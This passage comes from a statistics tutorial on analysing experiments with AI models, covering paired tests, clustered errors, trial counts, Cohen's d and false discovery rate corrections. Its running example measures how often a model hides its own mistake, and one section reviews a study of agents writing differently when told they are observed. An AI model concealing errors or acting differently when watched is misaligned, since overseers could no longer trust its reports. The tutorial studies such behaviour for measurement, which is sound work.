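$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{control}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{treatment}}^2}$$

For the running example this gives 15.6 points, more than twice the paired figure. The t falls to 0.96 and the p-value rises to 0.35. The model never hides its mistake in scenario 2 and nearly always does in scenario 5. The unpaired test counts this wide gap as uncertainty about the treatment, while taking differences within scenarios removes it.

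Miller shows that the gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two models' scores are correlated. The paired variance is smaller than the unpaired variance by twice the covariance of the scores divided by the number of questions. If the scores have equal variance, a correlation of 0.5 and no trial noise, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

Miller's text gives the reduction as a third, but the formula gives a half. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's advice, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. In the running example, the correlation between control and treatment rates is higher, at 0.83, presumably because both rates come from the same model.

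An unpaired test is still the right choice when the two conditions used different scenarios, or when a reader has only the two averages and their standard errors.

### Are the 48 scenarios independent?

Averaging the five repeats accounts for the dependence between them, but the 48 scenarios in the smoking audit are still not independent of each other, because each persona appears in four of them and each question in twelve.

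As an exception, the system prompt told the models not to recommend drugs to pregnant users. With this prompt, Grok 4.3's rate of naming the drugs on the pregnancy question fell from 90% to 12%. The published averages imply that its rate on the other three questions rose by about 12 points. The 10-point fall in the table combines these changes. Yousefi and colleagues left the pregnancy question out of their main comparisons of fact coverage for this reason, but the t-tests on 48 scenarios include it.

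The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro can be used to estimate how averaging by question changes the standard error. The average gain is 0.77 facts with a standard error of 0.19, so t is about 4.1 and p is below 0.001. But the published averages imply gains of about 0.75 for the general question, 1.4 for gummies and 1.9 for the necklace, and a loss of 1.0 for pregnancy. Nearly three quarters of the variation among the 48 differences is between the four questions. The four question averages have the same mean but a standard error of 0.64, so a t-test on them gives t(3) = 1.2 and p of about 0.3.

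Miller's general remedy for related questions is the clustered standard error. It adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so deviations that point the same way count in full and those that point in opposite directions cancel:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{S}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar{d})\Bigr)^2}$$

Here c runs over the groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was nearly twice as large on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, but only 10% larger on another reading test. Lin warns that the usual clustered standard error tends to be too small with fewer than about 20 groups, and that every method of this kind becomes highly unreliable with fewer than five independent models. The smoking audit has much the same problem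 because it has only four questions.

The audit's t-tests overstate the certainty of conclusions about smoking questions in general, and four questions are too few to support much of a conclusion about them. If the conclusions cover only the four questions asked, differences between questions no longer add uncertainty. The standard error for Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be about 0.10 if the personas are independent, so the published 0.19 is conservative. Yousefi and colleagues claim only this narrower result and say that the findings may not extend even to other questions about quitting.

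The personas are also related to one another. Claude Sonnet's 11-point rise in naming drugs came entirely from the three teenagers, whose rate went from 50% to 97%, while the rate for the other three ages changed by no more than about 2 points. GPT-5.5's rate for teenagers rose by 61 points, but its average rise isn't significant because the rates for older users fell slightly and the differences between scenarios were large. A t-test on all 48 differences tests only the average effect. Testing whether the gap between teenagers and adults narrowed would require comparing the change for teenagers with the change for adults, persona by persona.

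When scenarios share a factor, a researcher can average again at a higher level. *VirtualTrialHarness* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out virtual clinical trial protocols, tested 24 base items, called roots, in three environments with two repeats each. It averaged the repeats, then averaged the differences over the three environments, and treated the 24 roots as the sample.

### When averaging and a mixed-effects model agree

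A mixed-effects (or multilevel) model can analyse the individual trials without averaging them first. Lin notes that averaging is mathematically equivalent to such a model when every group has the same number of observations, so researchers needn't prefer the more complex method on principle.

A linear mixed-effects model agrees with the paired t-test only if it lets the effect of the condition vary between scenarios, which statisticians call a random slope. In the running example, both then give t(7) = 2.29. A model that lets only the overall rate vary between scenarios (a random intercept) assumes that the added sentence has the same effect in every scenario, and gives a standard error of 4.4 points, a t of 3.4 and a p-value below 0.001. An experimenter can therefore include a term for scenario and still get a p-value that is far too small. The sample code in Lin has only random intercepts,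 with a note that random slopes may be needed when the condition varies within items, as it does in this kind of experiment.

The two methods give different results when the number of trials differs between scenarios, perhaps because some runs failed. The t-test gives a scenario with five trials the same weight as one with fifty, whereas a mixed-effects model gives more weight to the better-measured one. Lin also recommends the mixed-effects model when items differ in difficulty in ways the researcher cares about, or when the design crosses two groupings, as the audit does with personas and questions. A mixed-effects model of the audit could separate variation between personas from variation between questions, but it would have only four questions from which to estimate the latter.

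### Choosing the number of scenarios and trials

For a fixed number of trials, the variance formula gives a lower variance with more scenarios and fewer trials in each. With the estimates from the running example, 320 trials could be divided as follows.

| Scenarios (S) | Trials per scenario and condition (K) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points either side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 8.2 | 26.0 |
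| 8 | 20 | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| 16 | 10 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.0 | 10.2 |
| 160 | 1 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The interval shrinks faster than the standard error because adding scenarios also brings the t distribution closer to the normal distribution. Most of the gain comes by 16 or 32 scenarios. These figures assume that the new scenarios are as varied as the original eight, so reaching 160 by changing the names in those eight would add little information.

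Miller turns the same formula round to find how many questions an experiment needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true average effect of size $\Delta$ at the 0.05 level,

$$S = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\tau^2 + \nu/K}{\Delta^2}$$

With 20 trials per scenario and condition, detecting an effect of 15 points would take 12 scenarios. That formula assumes a normal distribution, and using the t distribution instead adds about two scenarios. Detecting an effect of 10 points would take about 29. The running example, with eight scenarios, had well under an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found.

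Miller advises repeating each question until trial noise is small compared with the variance between questions. If a model's true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of its average score by a third, and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. When the answer is a single token and the model's probabilities are available, the experimenter can remove trial noise by using the probability as the score.

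How much repeats help varies widely between tests. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, compared with a single run, unlimited repeats would reduce the variance of a typical model's score by a factor of 1.34, which narrows the confidence interval by only 14%. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of problems, so there was little noise to remove. The temperature was also low, at 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the factor would be larger at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty.

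Trial noise is much larger in *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems that handle customer calls by voice. Bogavelli and colleagues split the variance of four systems' scores on 213 scenarios, with five trials each. Differences between trials made up 53% to 67% of the variance in completing the caller's task, and differences between scenarios made up the rest. They still used only three trials per scenario in their experiments with accents and background noise, so that they could cover more scenarios.

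They justified this by drawing three of the five trials at random many times, which gave a typical 95% range for task completion only 3.4 points wide. This is too narrow, because any three trials make up most of the five they came from. For one system, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, the published variances imply a width of about 6 points from trial noise alone, and about 10.5 points if the 213 scenarios are treated as a sample from a larger pool. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) draws its subsets from up to 40 runs per task, which largely avoids this problem when the subsets are small.

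Using three trials per scenario still looks sound. For the same system, increasing to five would narrow the interval only from 10.5 points to 9.8. Using the extra trials on new scenarios instead, for a total of 355 scenarios with three trials each, would narrow it to about 8.

Repeats help more when comparing two conditions or models, because pairing removes the differences in difficulty and trial noise then makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. In the running example, unlimited repeats could reduce the variance of the control rate by a factor of 2.7 compared with a single trial, and the variance of the difference by a factor of about 17. The same pattern appears in the voice test's airline scenarios, where trial noise made up 58% of the variance in task completion and 11.5% came from particular scenarios being harder for particular systems. A paired comparison of two systems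 would need about five trials per scenario to bring the noise down to the level of that variation.

Cost matters too, because a good scenario takes time to write and check while another trial may cost a fraction of a cent. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most precise design on a fixed budget. Adapted to paired differences, it is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\nu}{\tau^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new scenario}}{\text{cost of one more trial in each condition}}}$$

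In the running example, the first ratio is about 16, so K is four times the square root of the cost ratio. The best K is 4 if a new scenario costs no more than one extra pair of trials, and 20 if it costs 25 times as much. Values near the best K work nearly as well, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough.

Researchers can estimate $\nu$ and $\tau^2$ from a pilot. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem, because a single run can't separate trial noise from real variation. With only eight scenarios in the pilot, the estimate of $\tau^2$ could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

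A pilot can also identify scenarios where the behaviour never varies. Kübler and colleagues ran an uncompressed model ten times on a test of 12,032 questions and dropped the questions whose score never changed. This removed over 40% of the test but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 questions on which a compressed version later scored differently. In the running example, dropping scenario 2, where both rates are zero, raises the average effect from 15 to 17 points but raises t only from 2.29 to 2.40. Dropping such scenarios saves trials, but the average then describes only scenarios in which the behaviour sometimes occurs. The choice must also be based on pilot data, because dropping scenarios after seeing the treatment results would bias the test.

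## Debates between agents told they are watched, and what Cohen's d measures

A p-value doesn't show how large an effect is. Many reports measure that with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. The value of d depends heavily on which standard deviation the researcher picks, and in AI experiments some of the possible choices are tiny.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between AI agents to test whether a model writes differently when its prompt mentions an observer. In each debate, four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a temperature of 0.7 exchanged 40 messages over ten rounds. The topic was always whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. There were five conditions, each set by a notice in the prompt, with 20 debates per condition.

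| What the notice told the agents | Rise in word variety | Message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating them | 24.9% (5.4) | 1,205 (18.5) |
| They are being observed and evaluated, with no university mentioned | 24.2% (7.9) | 1,208 (11.6) |
| An automated AI system is observing and evaluating them, and no humans are | 22.2% (9.3) | 1,201 (17.4) |
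| Nobody is observing them | 20.6% (7.7) | 1,198 (17.5) |
| University researchers are their audience but are not observing or evaluating them | 17.7% (8.0) | 1,239 (16.7) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across sessions. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and the table shows how much it rose between the first round and the last.

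Covas and Hidalgo Toledo analysed both measures with an ANOVA (analysis of variance), which extends the t-test to more than two groups. Its statistic, F, is the variance between the condition means divided by the variance expected by chance, given the spread within conditions, so it is around 1 when the conditions have no effect. F was 2.79 (p = 0.031) for word variety and 19.55 (p < 0.001) for message length.

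They then compared each pair of conditions. For word variety, only one of the ten pairs differed significantly after correcting for the number of comparisons. Word variety rose 7.2 points more among agents observed by university researchers than among agents with a university audience, a d of 1.05. Messages in the audience condition were longer than in every other condition, and the means and standard deviations imply larger values of d, between 1.9 and 2.4. But these differences are only 31 to 41 characters, or about 3% of a message.

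The paper's title suggests a comparison between agents observed by researchers and agents observed by nobody. For word variety, this comparison gives a d of about 0.65 and was not significant after the correction. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also argue that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones. That difference is smaller (d of about 0.36) and was also not significant. They describe the evidence for it as partial.

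### What a d across sessions describes

Each session was a fresh run, so the 20 sessions in a condition are independent for claims about this setup. Their standard deviation measures how much the result varies between runs of the same debate with the same model and prompt. A d of 1.05 therefore means changing the notice shifted average word variety by about as much as a single run typically differs from the average run.

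Cohen's d doesn't show how the shift compares with differences between topics or models, since the experiment used only one topic and one model. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo list both among their limitations. Another limitation is that each condition had a single notice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being observed from the effect of the notice's wording. According to their description, the notice about university researchers also mentioned the agents' ethical alignment and how they represented their own nature, while the notice about being unobserved did not. In a debate about AI consciousness, that difference could easily change the vocabulary.

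Cohen's d also depends on the length of the debates, because each session's figure is an average over its messages. The paper quotes one message of 1,347 characters and another of 431, so single messages vary far more than the session averages. If the 40 messages in a session varied independently, a single message would have a standard deviation of about 111 characters, and the 34-character gap between the audience and university-observer conditions would give a d of 0.3 instead of 1.9.

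Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that a second run of four of the conditions gave almost the same results. The mean increases in word variety matched to one decimal place in three conditions and differed by 0.5 points in the fourth. Given the standard deviations in the table, the means of two independent sets of 20 sessions would typically differ by about 2 points, so agreement this close is very unlikely by chance. Unless the agreement is explained, the second run is hard to count as independent confirmation. Even a true replication would have reused the same notices and topic.

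### Five versions of d for one 15-point effect

In the running example, Cohen's d depends heavily on which standard deviation is used. The added sentence raised the average rate of hiding a mistake from 30% to 45%. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide for psychologists, uses subscripts to distinguish the versions of d. The main versions are applied to the example below.

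| Version | What the 15 points are divided by | Divisor (points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_z$ | Standard deviation of the eight scenario differences | 18.5 | 0.81 |
| $d_{av}$ | Average of the standard deviations of the scenario rates in the two conditions | 31.1 | 0.48 |
| $d_{rm}$ | Standard deviation of the differences, adjusted for the correlation between conditions | 31.4 | 0.48 |
| Glass's Δ | Standard deviation of the control rates alone | 29.6 | 0.51 |
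| $d_s$ on trials | Pooled standard deviation of single trials | 47.8 | 0.31 |

The first version, $d_z$, is the paired d from the smoking audit. It compares the average effect with its variation across scenarios. If the differences followed a bell curve, a $d_z$ of 0.81 would mean that about 79% of scenarios had a higher measured rate under treatment. In the data, six of the eight scenarios did.

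The second, $d_{av}$, compares the effect with how much the scenarios differ from one another in the first place. The two versions are linked by the correlation r between the conditions. When the two conditions have equal standard deviations,

$$d_z = \frac{d_{av}}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

so $d_z$ is the larger of the two whenever r is above 0.5. In the example r is 0.83. The third version, $d_{rm}$, uses the same relation to convert $d_z$ back to the scale of $d_{av}$. Glass's Δ is useful when the treatment might change the spread as well as the mean.

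The gap between $d_z$ and $d_{av}$ can be much wider than in the running example. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on sample sizes, gives made-up reaction times for ten people who recognise a word 17 milliseconds faster on average after a related word. Some are much faster than others overall, but nearly all speed up by a similar amount, so r is 0.95. The 17-millisecond difference gives a $d_z$ of 0.96 and a $d_{av}$ of 0.31.

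The last version in the table treats each trial as a 0 or 1. The standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), is then 46 points at a rate of 30% and 50 points at 45%, which pool to 47.8. This version measures the effect against how much single trials vary across all the scenarios. It is a legitimate description of the effect's size, even though the pooled test on the same trials is misleading.

All five versions tend to be too large in small samples. A standard deviation estimated from a few values is sometimes much too small, and dividing by it then inflates d by more than an equally large error in the other direction reduces it. Hedges' correction multiplies d by

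$$1 - \frac{3}{4\,\text{df} - 1}$$

where df is the degrees of freedom. With eight differences and 7 degrees of freedom the factor is 0.89, which lowers $d_z$ from 0.81 to 0.72. With 48 scenarios it would be 0.98. Lakens recommends reporting the corrected value, often under the name Hedges' g.

### Why d_z grows with the number of trials

Trial noise is part of the standard deviation of the scenario differences, so $d_z$ depends on K. With $\tau^2$ for the variance of the true effect and $\nu/K$ for the trial noise, as before, its expected value is roughly

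$$d_z \approx \frac{\text{average effect}}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \nu/K}}$$

With the estimates from the running example, the same 15-point effect would give these values.

| Trials per scenario and condition (K) | $d_z$ | $d_{av}$ | d on single trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

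An experimenter could therefore double $d_z$ by going from 5 trials to 200, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. The effect on $d_{av}$ is smaller, because most of the spread in the scenario rates comes from real differences between scenarios. The version based on single trials doesn't depend on K.

Experiments on people show the same pattern. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* recalculated the effects in a set of psychology experiments in which each person responded many times in each condition. The average $d_z$ was 0.76 with all the responses, but would have been 0.24 with a single response per condition. The tutorial presents the larger $d_z$ as an advantage, which it is for planning a study, because the study then needs fewer people. But $d_z$ is hard to interpret as a measure of how much a treatment changes behaviour without knowing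 K.

Fixed thresholds for $d_z$ have the same weakness. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested whether AI agents work out sales tax on cross-border invoices more accurately when they split the job. Santos used 40 cases with five repeats each and averaged the repeats before comparing. Two agents were right 11 percentage points more often than one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 21 points and a $d_z$ of 0.34. Santos had decided in advance to call a difference material only if its interval excluded zero and $d_z$ was at least 0.2. But with 40 cases, the interval excludes zero only when $d_z$ is at least about 0.3, so the $d_z$ condition had no effect. A minimum difference in percentage points would have added a real requirement.

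### Near-identical answers

When a model gives almost the same answer every time, the standard deviation is close to zero and d can be very large. Suppose a model answers a question on a seven-point scale 100 times in each condition. Under control it answers 4 99 times and 5 once, and under treatment it answers 5 99 times and 4 once. The means differ by 0.98 points and the standard deviation is 0.1, so d is 9.8. If people answering the same question had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same difference would give a d of 0.65. If the model had always answered 4 under control and 5 under treatment, the standard deviation would be zero and d would be undefined, even though the means would differ by one point.

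Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found many very large effect sizes when they used four models as stand-ins for human participants. They took 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, and collected 1,000 answers from each model for each setup. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, about a dozen effect sizes exceeded 4, and the largest was 21.6. In Many Labs 2, no effect exceeded 2 in either the original studies or the repeats.

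The 21.6 came from a study of whether people think a company executive caused a side effect on purpose. People are more likely to think so when the side effect is harmful. GPT-4o's d was 15.1 at a temperature of 0.1, 21.6 at 0.5 and 10.4 at 1. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, d was undefined at 0.1, 0.33 at 0.5 and 0.70 at 1. Much of the gap could reflect how consistently each model repeats its answers, so these figures don't show that the harm affected GPT-4o's answers many times more than Llama's.

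In most of the studies, effect sizes shrank as temperature rose, which supports Saynova and colleagues' explanation that low variance inflates them. But temperature can also change the means. In three cases a significant positive effect became a significant negative one at a different temperature, so raising the temperature is not a safe way to correct an inflated d.

Identical answers are common at low temperatures. At 0.1, Mistral 7B gave usable answers for 13 of the studies, but its answers varied enough to calculate an effect size for only five. Saynova and colleagues counted cases with no defined effect size as failures to replicate. That is reasonable if the model gave the same answer in both conditions, but less so if it always gave one answer under control and another under treatment, because the change was then completely consistent.

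Low variance can also make d smaller. If a model's answers cluster at one end of a scale, they have little room to differ, so the difference in means shrinks along with the standard deviation. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) therefore reports the standard deviations beside d. The audit asked six models to rate men and women on personality scales from 1 to 5. For emotionality, the average standard deviation within each sex ranged from 0.19 to 0.40 points, depending on the model and language. A gap of 0.2 points between the sexes would give a d of about 1 at the low end of that range and 0.5 at the high end. The audit also checked that Gemini still had a smaller gap than Claude and GPT in raw points.

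An enormous d can also result simply from dividing by a standard error instead of a standard deviation. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested models on sorting 200 news articles into four topics. One worked example in the prompt raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.53 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they report a d of 10.98. That implies a divisor of 0.031. If each article counts as right or wrong, the standard deviation at these scores is about 0.43, which gives a d of about 0.8. The implied divisor is close to the standard error of a score based on 200 articles, so the calculation probably used the standard error. A d calculated that way would keep growing as researchers added articles.

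The same lack of variation can mislead researchers who use a model to plan a study of people. Lin warns that putting the variance of model answers into a standard sample-size formula makes a human study appear to need far fewer participants than it does.

### Why "small" and "large" do not carry over

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens considers these values arbitrary and sees no reason to use them unless a finding is too new to compare with anything else. A small effect can also be important. Lakens gives the example of a treatment that reliably reduces suicide with a d of only 0.1.

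The labels have some meaning in psychology because the standard deviation usually reflects differences between people. A d of 0.5 means that the averages of two groups differ by half as much as a person typically differs from their group's average. Researchers also know what values to expect. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* puts the typical effect in psychology at about 0.4.

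In the watched debates, the standard deviation reflects differences between runs of the same program. An audience made messages 3% longer, which a reader would hardly notice, but the effect is more than twice Cohen's threshold for large. In the running example, the 15-point increase is large by $d_z$, just short of medium by $d_{av}$, and small when d is based on single trials. Dwivedi and Soni apply Cohen's thresholds to language models and add "very large" for values above 1.2. If a model's answers are nearly constant, almost any change would count as very large.

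### Percentage points and Cohen's h

For a behaviour that either happens or doesn't, the simplest measure of effect size is the difference in percentage points. In the running example it is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 30.5. The interval for $d_z$ runs from about −0.02 to 1.6. Under either measure, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one, but the percentage-point interval also shows how much the model's behaviour might change. More trials make the percentage-point estimate more precise without changing the quantity it estimates.

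A difference in points has one drawback, which is that it treats a rise from 50% to 55% the same as a rise from 0% to 5%. For rare and harmful behaviours, the second may matter much more. Cohen's h gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two rates, with the angles in radians. A rise from 50% to 55% gives an h of 0.10, and a rise from 90% to 95% gives 0.19. For the running example, h is 1.47 − 1.16 = 0.31. This matches the d based on single trials because, for moderate rates, h is close to the difference in rates divided by the standard deviation of one yes-or-no outcome. Unlike d, h is defined even when every trial in a condition has the same result, and it reaches its maximum of 3.14 when the rate changes from 0% to 100%.

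The usual interval for h requires the same care as a pooled test. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether models can control their own internal representations, gives the standard error as

$$\text{SE}_h = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of observations. This assumes that the observations are independent. With 160 trials in each condition it gives an interval from 0.09 to 0.53, which excludes zero. An interval based on the variation between the eight scenarios runs from about −0.01 to 0.63, in line with the t-test.

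### When a standardised effect is useful

The main argument for d is that it lets researchers compare studies that measure things differently. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), which compares models that look for unhelpful patterns of thinking in text, argues that effect sizes put results from different data sets on one scale and that machine-learning researchers rarely use them. Psychologists routinely combine results across studies. *Crossing effects in the tactile temporal order judgment task*, a review of experiments in which people judge the order of two touches, used $d_z$ because some studies reported the percentage of correct answers and others the slope of a curve, and these raw figures could not be meaningfully averaged.

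AI researchers face the same difficulty when one study scores answers from 1 to 5 and another from 1 to 10, or when the measure has no familiar unit, such as the change in word variety in the debates. But d puts studies on a common scale only if their standard deviations are comparable. In the running example, an experiment with 5 trials per scenario would give a $d_z$ of about 0.53, and one with 200 would give about 1.04 for the same effect. A reviewer combining them would wrongly conclude that they disagree. Standard deviations can also differ between models. In the smoking audit, an 11-point rise gave a paired d of 0.35 for Claude Sonnet and 0.23 for GPT-5.5.

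Lakens generally recommends $d_{av}$ with Hedges' correction for combining studies, because it is comparable between paired and unpaired designs, and keeps $d_z$ for calculating sample sizes. *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?*, a study of the colours people associate with words, reports both where it can. For language models, $d_{av}$ still has the problem of near-identical answers. Dividing by the same number for every model and temperature, such as the standard deviation of human answers to the same questions, would avoid this.

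Many AI behaviour experiments don't need a standardised effect. If every study measures how often a model does something, the results are already in percentage points, and a reviewer can combine them directly. Readers can calculate whichever version of d they need if a report gives K and the rate for each scenario in each condition.

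## Games between pairs of agents, and correcting many tests with the false discovery rate

A report that tests every model and scenario separately will usually contain some false positives, even if each test uses the right unit of analysis. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had this problem in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, where one experiment involved 96 tests. They studied whether AI agents behave more steadily in a repeated game when they can send each other a short message before each move. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding.

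Two agents running on the same model played ten rounds, each choosing A or B in every round without seeing the other's choice. The four games share the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 but differ in which choices earn them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents who choose A get 3 points each and two who choose B get 1 each, but if one chooses B and the other A, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. The prompt placed each game in one of six settings, such as business, friendship or diplomacy. Four small open models (Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3) played every game in every setting. For each combination of model, game and setting, 100 pairs sent messages and 100 did not, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

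The outcome was the switching rate, or how often an agent changed its choice from one round to the next. Each pair had 18 opportunities to switch, nine per agent, but these weren't independent because both agents saw what happened in earlier rounds. Lorè and colleagues therefore used the pair as the unit of analysis. They used the bootstrap, which draws whole pairs at random with replacement from each condition, keeping each pair's 18 opportunities together, and then recalculates the difference in switching rate. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the difference varies.

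On average, messages cut the switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. After a false discovery rate correction, the rate fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, rose significantly in five, and did not change significantly in 20. Qwen and Granite account for 48 of the 71 falls. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched after every round. Lorè and colleagues note that these models may tend not to repeat the last letter they produced, a possibility that a correction for multiple tests cannot rule out.

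### The families of tests in the cheap-talk study

A family is a set of tests across which a researcher controls an error rate. The 96 tests formed one family, and three follow-up experiments added several more.

In the first follow-up, Lorè and colleagues replayed the choices of 20 pairs from each combination, changed only the latest message, and recorded the model's probability of choosing A. They averaged these probabilities within each pair before running the bootstrap. The second follow-up used the same pairs and varied both the partner's last move and the tone of its message. In the third, they removed one component of Qwen's and Falcon's internal activity during the Prisoner's Dilemma, at one of 14 layers (stages of processing) at a time. They then compared 60 runs per layer with matching normal runs.

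| Experiment | Tests corrected together | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 96 combinations of model, game and setting | 71 falls and 5 rises in switching |
| Altered messages | 6 comparisons with no message, per model | 19 of 24 over the four models, judging by the published intervals |
| Altered messages | 5 contrasts between kinds of message, per model | Includes a benefit of real messages over irrelevant text, in all four models |
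| Last move and tone | 4 models, games combined | All 4 |
| Last move and tone | 16 combinations of model and game | 15 |
| Removed component | 14 layers, per model and outcome | For switching, layers 20, 22 and 24 in both models, and 26 in Falcon |

Removing the component at Qwen's layer 28 raised the switching rate by 7.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 14.0. That interval implies a p-value of about 0.02, which would be significant if this were the only test. But it is the fourth-smallest of 14 p-values, so the correction raises it to about 0.07, just above the threshold for significance.

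### What the false discovery rate controls

If messages had no effect anywhere, 96 tests at the 0.05 level would still produce 4.8 significant results on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 99%.

The older methods control the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in the family of tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, m. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results.

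The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser standard in 1995. If R is the number of results declared significant and V is the number of those that are false positives, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of their ratio:

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

The maximum in the denominator sets the ratio to zero when nothing is significant. Controlling the FDR at 5% means that, on average over many repetitions of a study, false positives make up at most 5% of the significant results, though the share in any one study can be higher. If none of the effects in a family is real, every significant result is false, so the FDR equals the familywise error rate.

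### The Benjamini-Hochberg steps

Suppose the experimenter in the running example measured six behaviours in the same trials and ran a scenario-level t-test on each. Hiding a mistake has its p-value of 0.056, and the other five behaviours have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.032 and 0.41. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at the 5% level has three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
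2. Compare the p-value at rank k with a cut-off of 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its cut-off, and declare that result and every result ranked before it significant.

Researchers usually report adjusted p-values, which give the smallest FDR level at which each result would still be significant. The adjusted value at rank i is

$$\tilde{p}_{(i)} = \min_{k \ge i} \frac{m\,p_{(k)}}{k}$$

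For the fourth result this is 0.032 × 6/4 = 0.048, and for the fifth it is 0.056 × 6/5 = 0.067.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg | Holm | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.192 | 0.118 |
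| 5 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.067 | 0.112 | 0.336 | 0.165 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.050 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |

Four results pass at 5% under Benjamini-Hochberg, but only one passes under Holm or Bonferroni. Because the third step uses the largest passing rank, a result can pass even when it misses its own cut-off. If the second p-value were 0.020 instead of 0.012, it would miss its cut-off of 0.017 but still be significant, with an adjusted value of 0.042, because results further down the list pass.

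The procedure becomes more lenient as more results pass. In the cheap-talk study 76 of the 96 tests passed, so the final cut-off was 0.05 × 76/96, or about 0.040. The Bonferroni cut-off would have been 0.0005.

An adjusted value of 0.048 describes the whole set of four results. It isn't a 4.8% chance that this particular result is false, since the weakest result in the set is more likely to be false than the strongest.

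### When the tests depend on one another

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure controls the FDR when the tests are independent. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended the proof to tests with a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a small p-value in a test where there is no real effect never makes small p-values in the other tests less likely.

Tests that share a control group are often positively dependent in this way. In the cheap-talk study, each model's six altered-message conditions are compared with the same no-message reference. If that reference is too high by chance, all six differences shift in the same direction. The proof covers one-sided tests of this kind but not two-sided tests in general, although simulations have generally found that the procedure stays close to its stated level for two-sided tests too. Positive dependence also makes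 false positives cluster, so most studies have none and a few have several, even though the average share of false discoveries stays below 5%.

The condition can fail if an experimenter tests for a rise in each of several mutually exclusive behaviours, such as hiding a mistake, admitting it and blaming someone else. A chance rise in one then tends to come with a fall in the others.

For such cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli devised a version that works under any form of dependence. It multiplies the Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted values by

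$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

and caps them at 1. For six tests the factor is 2.45, which leaves only the first result in the example significant. For 96 tests it is about 5.1. The factor protects against the worst possible dependence, so it is usually stricter than the data require.

### Adjusted p-values and q-values

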